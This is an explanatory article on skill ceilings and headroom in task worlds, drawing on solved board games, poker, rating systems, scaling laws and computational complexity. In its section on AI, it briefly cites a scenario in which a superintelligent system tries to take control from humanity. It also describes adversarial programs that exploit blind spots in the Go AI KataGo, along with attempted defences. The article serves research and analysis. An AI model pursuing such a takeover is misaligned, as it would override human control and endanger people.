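# Closed and Open-Ended Task Worlds and the Headroom They Give to Intelligence

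## What headroom means, and what makes a task world closed or open-ended

A task world is an environment together with the goals an agent can pursue in it. Tic-tac-toe, chess and running a shop for profit in a particular town are all task worlds. The agent may be a person, a computer program or a firm. Task worlds differ in how much they reward ability. In some, a beginner soon plays as well as anyone could, while in others the best players alive are still far from the best possible play.

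The skill ceiling of a task is the best performance any agent could reach on it. Headroom is the gap between the performance reached so far and that ceiling. A task is saturated when the ceiling is so near that added ability barely improves performance. A closed task world has fixed rules and goals and a best result that an agent can reach. An open-ended task world keeps presenting new challenges that an agent can learn from. This is a starting definition, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. A closed world can still be hard. Chess has fixed rules and, in principle, a best result, but the strongest human players are far from reaching it.

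### Performance against ability

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves for each increase in its ability, or the slope of the curve when performance is plotted against ability. Two invented curves show the main possibilities. Performance at ability $a$ is $100(1-2^{-a})$ on the first and $50\log_2(1+a)$ on the second.

| Ability | Curve that flattens | Curve that keeps rising |
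|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 99.2 | 150 |
| 15 | 99.997 | 200 |

The flattening curve has a ceiling at 100, and each extra unit of ability halves the remaining headroom, so going from ability 7 to 15 adds less than one point. The rising curve has no ceiling, so its headroom is unlimited at every level of ability. Its returns still fall, since going from 7 to 15 adds 50 points, the same as the first unit of ability. Falling returns therefore do not show that a ceiling exists, and an observer who has seen only agents of ability 1 and below could not confidently tell the curves apart.

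Performance can also flatten because something other than ability has run short. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made this point in an essay that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, more pilots do not help an air force that has run out of planes. He proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high.

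*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as a collection of tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest, and a parameter $\theta$, always negative, sets how much the slow tasks hold up the others. In the short run, a 1% rise in the machines' productivity speeds up progress by $s$%, where $s$ is the machines' share of research spending. That share shrinks as the machines improve, because spending shifts to the tasks that only people can do.

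Suppose machines do half the tasks and $\theta=-1$. Compared with machines that merely match people on cost, machines 100 times as cost-effective make progress 3.3 times as fast, and machines 10,000 times as cost-effective make it 3.9 times as fast. However cost-effective the machines become, the speedup never exceeds 4 times. If machines did 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 100 times, so the ceiling depends on the share of tasks machines do, which may change. The ceiling applies only to the speed of progress, so the thing being improved, such as how long heart patients live, can keep rising.

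*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. AI grows quickly while physical capital and labour do not, and each side needs the other, so the returns to intelligence saturate no matter how fast AI scales. This saturation comes from a shortage of the other inputs and would ease if they became plentiful, whereas in tic-tac-toe no additional input would help.

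### Tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns putting an X or an O in a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a line wins. Each square holds an X, an O or nothing, which gives $3^9$ = 19,683 patterns, but most of these cannot arise in play. *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the number of legal positions at 5,478, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position. A game can run from start to finish in 255,168 ways, according to *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022), and a computer can go through all of them.

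The usual method is minimax, which works backwards from finished games. A finished game has the value 1 if X won, 0 if it was a draw and −1 if O won. A position in which X is to move is worth the highest value among the positions X can move to, and a position in which O is to move is worth the lowest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives an example with different values, in which the first player chooses among three moves, the opponent's best replies would leave values of 1, 2 and 1, and the position is therefore worth 2. Minimax gives the empty tic-tac-toe board a value of 0, so the game is a draw under perfect play, as *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) also reports. Tic-tac-toe is therefore a solved game, meaning that people know both the result under perfect play and a method for achieving it.

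A value of 0 means that each player has a method that avoids defeat against any opponent, even one with unlimited memory and computing power. So no agent can beat a child who plays carefully.

The child's short method is to complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and otherwise prevent a fork, which is a position with two open threats that a single move cannot block. Suppose X opens in a corner. The child must take the centre. If she takes an adjacent corner instead, X takes the free corner next to its first mark, and she has to block between the two Xs. X then takes the last corner, which threatens two lines, and wins.

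The word "careful" matters here, because a child who has not yet learned to use forks can lose in the way described above. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), but the psychologists Siegler and Crowley, in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, worked with nine-year-olds who still played by winning and blocking alone. When shown the forking strategy, these children judged it even smarter than their own.

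A perfect player gains only from its opponent's mistakes. In a trial in *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a minimax program played 1,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. It won 996, drew 4 and lost none. A cleverer agent that studied the random player's habits could have won at most four more games, and it could not have improved at all against an opponent that made no mistakes. The most an agent can win therefore depends on its opponent, which is part of the task world.

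All of this assumes that the players keep to the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a physical game of chess, such as annoying, drugging or shooting the opponent, offering a bribe, or switching pieces while nobody is looking. The same options exist in a physical game of tic-tac-toe. The entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to a given mind, to the extent that the space of strategies is too large and irregular for that mind to find all the best ones, and the domain's known mechanics do not easily let it set firm limits on what can happen or what someone could achieve. The entry puts "logical tic-tac-toe", the game as pure rules, at one end of a spectrum, real-world tic-tac-toe further along, and the real world as a whole at the far end. Whether a task world is closed depends on what actually confines the agent, and an unenforced rule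 does not confine it.

### Two reasons for small headroom

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask whether there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in virtually all domains. By superintelligence they mean an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. They point out that headroom can be small because a task is so easy that humans do it almost perfectly. Tic-tac-toe, for example, leaves no headroom because people can play it perfectly. Headroom can also be small because a task has a low ceiling, meaning it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

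AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates the range with three games. Tic-tac-toe is trivial. People fall well short of the best play in chess, where the strongest program has beaten the strongest human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, because tiny errors in the starting motion grow too fast (this is chaos in the mathematical sense). Pinball still leaves a little headroom because, as AI Impacts notes, a machine could react faster than a person or hit the ball so that it stays out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

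The best possible performance on a task may fall short of perfection and still be far better than the best human's. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter objected that a lack of omniscience and a lack of headroom above humans are separate claims. The objection seems right, so a proof that nobody can predict some system perfectly shows little about headroom until someone has also measured how well people predict it now.

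### Endless problems, endless scores, endless value

When people call a field inexhaustible, they may mean that its problems never run out, that the score can always go higher, or that solving one more problem is always worth something. A field can have some of these properties without the others.

Tic-tac-toe belongs to an infinite family of games in which players try to get some number of marks in a row on a board of some size. There is no limit to the number of boards, but the score on each is limited because a player can only win, draw or lose. Solving another board can also become pointless once a general result is known. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* includes the result that $n$ in a row on an $n$ by $n$ board is a draw for every $n$ of 3 or more, so anyone who knows this has no reason to work out 40 in a row on a 40 by 40 board. An endless supply of games can even be useless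 to intelligence from the start, as in snakes and ladders, where players can always start a new game but their choices never affect the result.

A task's score can keep rising after further gains stop being useful. Computing the digits of π has no maximum score because there is always another digit, but no practical calculation needs more than a few dozen. Jones's model separates score from value by first measuring progress and then weighting it by what it is worth, such as the value of an added year of healthy life.

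Work can also remain valuable when there is no headroom for skill. A doctor who always makes the right diagnosis cannot improve her score, but each new patient matters as much as the last. Her time is limited, so a second doctor just like her would do more good than any increase in her intelligence. Unlimited benefits from intelligence therefore require more than an endless supply of valuable work. Greater ability must also improve the results of some of that work or make it possible to solve problems that were too hard before.

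### How one could know that a ceiling is near

The best evidence of a task's ceiling is a proof of optimal play. For tic-tac-toe, such a proof establishes the ceiling exactly and gives a method for reaching it, and no smarter player could overturn it.

A mathematical upper bound is weaker, because it rules out doing better than some level without showing that anyone can reach it. One example is a classic argument about games in the tic-tac-toe family. Suppose the second player had a winning method. The first player could then mark any square, pretend to be the second player, and follow that method. If it called for a square she already held, she could mark any free one instead, because an extra mark never hurts in these games. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player can never do better than draw against perfect play, on any board. The argument covers even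 the three-dimensional 5×5×5 game, whose cells can be filled in $3^{125}$ ways. That game remains unsolved, and nobody has established whether the second player can hold a draw. Heninger and Johnson hope to prove low ceilings in a comparable way for predictions about chaotic systems, though they concede that proof is harder for the messier systems people mostly care about.

Often there is no proof of either kind, only a plateau where agents of very different strength all score about the same. This may mean that higher scores are impossible, or that the agents share a blind spot. *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2019) treats depth as relative to whoever is playing, and examples support this. Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go, the programs that beat human champions, found strategies or levels of depth that people had not considered. A learning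 program playing Q*bert, an arcade game from 1982, found a glitch that nobody had known about. People could not have inferred any of this from a plateau in human scores.

The scoring can also create a plateau or hide one. One informal measure of a game's depth is the longest chain of players in which each beats the next about 60% of the time. The post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* tests this measure on two invented games. In coin-chess, a three-sided coin decides whether one player wins, the other wins, or they play a game of chess. In deca-chess, they play ten games of chess and the player with more wins takes the match. Ignoring draws in single games, a player who wins 60% of her chess games wins about 53% of the time at coin-chess if the coin is fair. At deca-chess she wins 63% of matches, ties 20% and loses 17%. Her chess skill is the same in both, but the scores make coin-chess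 look nearly saturated and deca-chess look deep. A plateau is better evidence that little headroom remains when the agents learned in very different ways and luck has little effect on the score.

### Why it matters for AI

For AI, the practical question is how far machines could surpass people, and on which tasks. AI Impacts connects this question to scenarios in which a superintelligent system tries to take control from humanity. People would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below the ceiling on many of the skills that matter in such a contest, but they might not be at much of one if, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, they were already close to the ceiling on many of them. It also matters how much skill each increase in intelligence adds, because this affects how fast to expect AI's abilities to take off and what it would be like to deal with a system only slightly smarter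 than a person.

A related claim concerns the graph's other axis, ability. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes a March 2026 conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimal bound, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, with little left to smooth past some point. Such a bound would limit ability itself, whereas a skill ceiling limits what any amount of ability can achieve on a given task, and either limit could exist without the other. Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds but still expects large gains from AI, because people can run more and more copies of a machine in parallel and because computers handle far more data, far faster, than a person can. Like adding the second doctor, these gains increase the amount of work done and can leave the skill ceiling on each task unchanged.

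## Board games that are solved or nearly solved

Tic-tac-toe has a known ceiling on how well it can be played, because a computer can work through every game. Checkers, Othello and one form of poker are far larger, but researchers have found their ceilings too. Chess and Go also have ceilings, but nobody knows how far they are above today's best programs. The solved games help researchers judge the unsolved ones, because they let researchers directly compare how strong a player looks with how well it actually plays.

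### Why a best result must exist

Backward induction means reasoning from the end of a game to its start, as minimax does in tic-tac-toe. It works for any game in which two players take turns, one player's gain is the other's loss, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part and play must stop after a limited number of moves. This limit ensures that the reasoning reaches the starting position, which must therefore be a win, a loss or a draw for the first player with perfect play.

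Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that all finite two-player games of perfect information have a solution, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). Chess is finite because its rules end a game after too many repetitions or too many moves without progress. So exactly one of three statements about chess is true: White can always win, Black can always win, or each side can always avoid losing. The theorem does not establish which statement is true or which move a player should make. Working out the value of every position is infeasible, since *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) estimates that chess has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions, and the work grows explosively with the size of the board.

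### What counts as solving a game

Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if people know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if they also have a method that secures this result from the starting position with a reasonable amount of computing. It is strongly solved if they have such a method for every position that can arise, including those reached only through mistakes.

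Hex is an example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. If the second player had a winning method, the first player could borrow it, and Hex cannot end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning method. On large boards nobody knows what it is. A method must also run with reasonable computing resources to count. Otherwise a minimax program for chess, which is only a few lines long, would qualify even though it would run for longer than the universe has existed.

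A weak solution guarantees a minimum result, but a player following it may still settle for a draw after the opponent blunders. This matters in nine men's morris, where in many drawn positions one player is a single small mistake away from losing. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) presents an "ultra-strong" solution, which adds a preference for moves that give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong. Two players can therefore both be perfect, in the sense that neither ever spoils a result, and still win very different numbers of games against the same imperfect opponent.

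### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible positions. Schaeffer and colleagues searched from both ends of the game to prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Their programs worked backwards from the end of the game, labelling every position with one piece on the board as a win, a loss or a draw, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. That gave a database of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Another program searched forwards from the start of the game until its lines of play reached the database. Players must capture when they can, which clears pieces quickly and makes the two searches meet sooner.

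The forward search could skip most positions because, to show that a player can hold a draw, a program needs only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. With $b$ moves available at each turn and a game lasting $d$ turns, a full search would cover $b^d$ positions, while the best case is about $b^{d/2}$. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that their forward search covered about $10^{14}$ positions. The work began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001. Computing the databases for up to eight pieces took seven years the first time and one month after the work resumed.

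Before checkers was solved, Marion Tinsley seemed to play it as well as possible. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but almost all his opponents were human, so his record cannot show how often he reached a losing position that his opponent failed to exploit. He narrowly beat the program Chinook in 1992, but by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human. The later proof that perfect play leads to a draw established a limit that even Chinook could not pass. Grandmasters had correctly guessed this result for decades, though they could not play perfectly themselves.

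Othello has roughly $10^{28}$ positions, about twenty million times as many as checkers. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a single-author preprint, reports that it is also a draw with perfect play. Players place discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs, and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares, used the Othello program Edax to estimate the result of each, and picked out 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would make the whole game a draw. Confirming these required the results of about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax searched to the end of the game. Where a result contradicted the estimate, Takizawa searched whatever further positions the proof needed. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

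Edax examined about $1.5\times10^{18}$ Othello positions, or one for every 6.5 billion that exist. Much of this effort went into positions that already looked clearly won or lost, and Takizawa concluded that nobody can shorten such a proof by trusting the program's judgement in these cases. A hardware fault could in principle have corrupted the calculation, but nearly all of it ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and the software and data are public. The solution is only a weak one. Takizawa's program never loses, but it does not reliably punish blunders. Takizawa proposes the term "semi-strong" for a future program that would always choose the best move.

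### Poker

Backward induction fails when players hold hidden cards. A poker player cannot tell which of many positions she is in, so she has to choose one way of acting for all of them and bet unpredictably enough not to give her cards away. The solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that neither can raise her average winnings by changing only her own. These strategies usually involve probabilities, such as bluffing with a certain hand a certain share of the time.

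In 2015, Bowling and colleagues published a solution to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A player can face $3.19\times10^{14}$ different decisions in it, or $1.38\times10^{13}$ after removing symmetries. Their method, CFR+, starts with a poor strategy and repeatedly plays it against itself. At each decision, it keeps a running total of "regret" for each action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did. In the next round, it picks actions in proportion to their regret. Totals cannot fall below zero, so an action that once looked bad is tried again as soon as it proves useful. Compression reduced the storage needed from 262 terabytes to under 11.

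The result is an approximation. Against the opponent best suited to beat it, the final strategy, called Cepheus, earns 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the standard unit of stakes) per hand less than perfect play would guarantee. Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a mistake, which makes about 61 million hands. Winnings on a single hand vary by about 5 big blinds, so over that many hands luck could still shift the average by about one thousandth of a big blind. The opponent could not be confident that Cepheus was imperfect, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" weakly solved. The table compares the three solutions.

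| | Checkers | Othello | Heads-up limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $5\times10^{20}$ positions | about $10^{28}$ positions | $3.19\times10^{14}$ decisions |
| Method | database of endings plus forward search | forward search | repeated self-play with CFR+ |
| Work done | $3.9\times10^{13}$ positions backwards, about $10^{14}$ forwards | about $1.5\times10^{18}$ positions | 1,579 passes through the game |
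| Computing | dozens of computers, 1989 to 2007 with a break | roughly 1,300 years on one 3 GHz processor core | 900 core-years, spread over 68.5 days |
| Result | draw | draw | dealer wins 0.088 to 0.090 big blinds a hand |
| Remaining error | none, if the computation is correct | none, if the computation is correct | under 0.001 big blinds a hand |

The 1,300-year figure for Othello comes from the number of positions and the search speed that Takizawa reports. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer, two leading researchers on such games, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest version that people play competitively, so their prediction still stands for the larger ones.

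### How draws squeeze ratings together

In chess and Go there is no perfect player to compare with, so people rely on ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference $D$ between two players' numbers predicts the stronger player's average score $E$, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}\qquad\text{or, turned round,}\qquad D=400\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

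Suppose a perfect player scored 52% against today's best chess engine, with 4 wins and 96 draws in 100 games. The perfect player would then be only $400\log_{10}(0.52/0.48)\approx 14$ Elo points stronger. In general, if the engine draws a share $d$ of its games against a player who never loses, the gap between them is $400\log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$ points.

| Share of games the engine draws | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
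|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 96% | 52% | 14 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

Draws can hide large differences in skill. Suppose two engines play 1,000 games, and the stronger wins 150, loses 5 and draws 845. It wins thirty times as often as it loses, but its score of 57.25% puts it only 51 Elo points ahead. In a game without draws, the same ratio of wins to losses would put it 591 points ahead.

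Two nearly perfect programs can finish level even in a game without draws. In Hex, the first player wins with perfect play. If the programs play each opening position twice and swap sides, whichever moves first wins almost every time, so they finish about level. The same would happen in Go under scoring rules that make ties impossible. When both programs play almost perfectly, the outcome of almost every game depends on the starting position, which neither player chose.

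### How close the best chess engines are

The strongest chess engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore make them start from preset openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each pair of engines plays the same opening twice with colours reversed, so a stronger engine can win with the better side and avoid losing with the worse one. Tournament checkers players similarly choose the first three moves at random, because they found the standard start dull. The rating gaps between engines depend partly on the openings, so a larger gap in one tournament than in another need not mean a larger difference in skill.

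The many draws between top chess engines fit the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play and that the best engines seldom make losing mistakes. But the engines would also draw often if they shared the same blind spots, since an engine cannot exploit a mistake that it does not recognise. Even an engine's score against a perfect player would leave some doubt about its strength, because the score would depend on how the perfect player chose among the moves that keep the draw. A perfect player that chose among these moves at random would win fewer games than one that set traps.

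Chess programmers have built endgame tablebases, databases like the one for checkers, that give the perfect result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including kings. An engine that consults them has no headroom left in those positions. Perfect play can extend far beyond what people can plan. In the checkers database, one position with ten pieces is a forced win that takes 279 turns, counting both players' moves. But a chess game starts with 32 pieces, and because captures are not compulsory, most lines of play take a long time to reach seven. Takizawa suggests that chess may be the next great game to be weakly solved, and that this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

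*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines beyond a certain strength can already beat any human, though they may keep improving with exponentially more computing. Beating people at chess and playing chess well are different task worlds, and the first is saturated. The second has limited headroom because the game is finite, but engines could keep improving at it as computing grows by many orders of magnitude.

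### Strength against computing power

Small boards let researchers track programs' progress all the way to perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) did this with Hex, training about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself and learns to imitate the better moves found by searching through possible continuations. An existing program plays perfectly on all of these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero on the rating scale and measure how far below it each network was.

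Above a minimum level, ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until the best networks matched perfect play and stopped improving. Each step up in board size added about 500 points to the rating gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the computation needed to reach perfect play by seven. Reaching almost perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the sevenfold growth continued, a 13×13 board would need $7^4$, or 2,401, times as much computation, about 300 days on the same card. Jones also found that a network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to perform equally well.

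Jones described the gain as winning about two thirds of games with twice the opponent's computation, and compared it to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other $m$, each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$, which is two thirds with twice as many draws. In the Elo formula, this gives exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in computation, a slope that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses as a reference line for measuring how efficiently AI systems turn computation into strength. The Hex slope is steeper, at 500 points per tenfold increase, so a player with twice the computation wins about 70% of games. Jones allowed that the resemblance to the lottery might be a coincidence.

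The slope differs in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles and each turn ends with a rotation of part of the board. In both games ratings rose by about 220 points per tenfold increase in computation, so a player with twice the computation of its opponent wins only about 59% of games. Ratings eventually levelled off, and Neumann and Gros checked these plateaus against solvers. In Connect Four the largest networks came within 10 points of a perfect player, so the plateau there was a real ceiling. The Pentago plateau is somewhat weaker evidence of a ceiling because the solver available for comparison was only nearly perfect.

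In all three games, ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation until play was nearly perfect. An observer therefore cannot tell from a steady rise whether perfect play is far off or one more increase in computation away.

More recent experiments show that a program can also stop improving well below the ceiling. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. Beyond a certain size, the ratings fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the fall did not mark the ceiling for that game. Neumann and Gros attribute the fall to the way Oware games end. Players capture pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same few positions, which appear very often in training. The largest networks improved at these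 endings but forgot openings they had already learned, even though openings matter much more.

A better training method can also raise the level at which a program stops improving. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), a new way of steering self-play scored 50 to 122 rating points above two existing methods in 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. A 122-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of games. For chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network, trained from scratch in 2.5 days, that was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Its progress levelled off during training, which the paper attributes to the training recipe. Search still added almost 1,600 points at that stage, so the network's rating without search was far below any limit set by the game.

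### What a plateau can hide

Poker is a clean test of plateaus because Cepheus can serve as a nearly perfect opponent, and researchers can calculate how much each older program would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Poker programs met in a yearly competition from 2006. Each year's best programs beat their predecessors by small margins and seemed to be approaching perfect play. Bowling and colleagues later measured these programs' losses, which are given below in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

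| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The 2009 program did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessor, though within the margin of error, but it could lose 65% more than its predecessor to a worst-case opponent. The 2011 and 2012 programs did about equally well against Cepheus, but one was almost three times as vulnerable as the other. An equilibrium strategy such as Cepheus limits its own losses and does not look for an opponent's weaknesses, so a program can lose very little to it and still have weaknesses. A player's distance from perfect play can therefore be measured by how much it loses to a perfect opponent or by how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it,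 and the second amount can be many times the first.

No one knows how far the best Go players are from perfect play. The game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and no perfect player exists on the full board to measure against. The best available evidence is that more search still helps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and far stronger still when it searches ten million. The lower setting must therefore be some way short of perfect play, and the higher one may be too.

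Wang and colleagues obtained a minimum for the second distance by training a program to beat KataGo. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and could also query KataGo's network for its response to a position. The first program they trained exploited a quirk in the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. It then passed as well, which ended the game at a point where the scoring rules favoured it. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

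Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new program against it. This program found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It sets up a small group of stones, which KataGo encircles, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The program was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

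A perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against any opponent, because it always wins with the colour that perfect play favours. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against the opponent described above, so the win rate it could guarantee was at least 47 percentage points below a perfect player's, where the largest possible gap is 50. At ten million positions per move, the gap was still at least 22 points.

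The program that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. Its wins therefore do not show that anyone plays better Go in general, and if no ordinary opponent ever finds the trap, KataGo's results against ordinary opponents may still be close to the best possible. They do show that KataGo is vulnerable to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses, and the trap works even for players who have no copy of KataGo. Human experts learned the strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs. KataGo's rating was far above every human's, but this did not show that it played well in all the positions a human could bring about.

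Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, so they cannot capture exceptions to this pattern. Some researchers had expected the pattern to hold more often in Go as players improve. Self-play can leave a program's weaknesses undiscovered even after millions of games, because both players have the same weaknesses and neither will attack a kind of position that both misjudge.

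In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the fault. KataGo's developer had already added positions with the dangerous rings to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computation used for the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against a KataGo searching 512 positions per move, well above the level needed to surpass humans.

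For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The final version rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, despite using less than 5% as much computation in training. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type to test whether the network was the cause. The new program reached professional level, but the ring attack beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only an opponent of the same strength and habits may discourage exploration.

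More search helped in every case but did not fully stop the attacks. Even when the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defence searched 65,536 positions per move, the last attacker in the series won 42% of games by capturing a ring of stones, a threat that novices can easily learn to defend against.

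## Problems too hard to solve exactly

Researchers could solve checkers and Othello because the boards are small. The work needed to solve a game grows quickly with board size, as it did in Hex. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it exactly grow too fast to be practical. An intractable problem can leave headroom that no agent will ever use up, but an agent may gain very little from each increase in ability.

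### How fast the work grows

Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps. Mathematicians call growth like $n$, $n^2$ or any other fixed power of $n$ polynomial, and growth like $2^n$ exponential. If an agent can just manage problems of size 100 and then gets a million times as much computing power, the size it can manage next depends on how the work grows.

| Work for a problem of size $n$ | Largest manageable size after the increase |
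|---|---|
| $n$ | 100,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 100,000 |
| $n^3$ | 10,000 |
| $2^n$ | 120 |

Computer scientists usually treat polynomial methods as efficient and exponential ones as inefficient. Scott Aaronson (2011) concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this is crude, since a method taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking $n^{10000}$, though such growth rates are rare.

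The worst-case complexity of a problem is the work that the best possible method needs on the hardest instance of each size. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time even in the worst case. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding one may be much harder. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but almost all complexity theorists believe they do.

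EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. Its hardest members, the EXPTIME-complete problems, provably need more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Some mathematical questions have no general method of solution, even with unlimited time and memory, but all the problems below are solvable in principle.

### Chess, checkers and Go on boards of any size

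A game can have a huge number of possible moves and still be easy. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel illustrates this with nim, in which players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last token wins. Nim of moderate size has more moves than chess, but a player can win by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), taking one token from the last heap leaves 011, 101 and 110, with two 1s in each column. Any reply makes the number of 1s odd in at least one column, and the player can always make every column even again.

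In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary chess position on an $n$-by-$n$ board is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method works on boards of every size. *Playing games with algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2009) describes their version of chess, which has one king a side and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. Robson proved EXPTIME-completeness for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

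The chess proof turns a logic game into a chess position. Stockmeyer and Chandra had already shown that solving this game takes exponential time. Players take turns switching variables between true and false, and a player loses when a particular formula comes true. For each variable, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein placed a rook that can safely stand on only two squares, one for true and one for false. The rook's position opens or closes a corridor for a queen, and White can force checkmate exactly when the first player can win the logic game. A quick method for solving all chess positions would therefore also solve the logic game quickly, which Stockmeyer and Chandra's result rules out.

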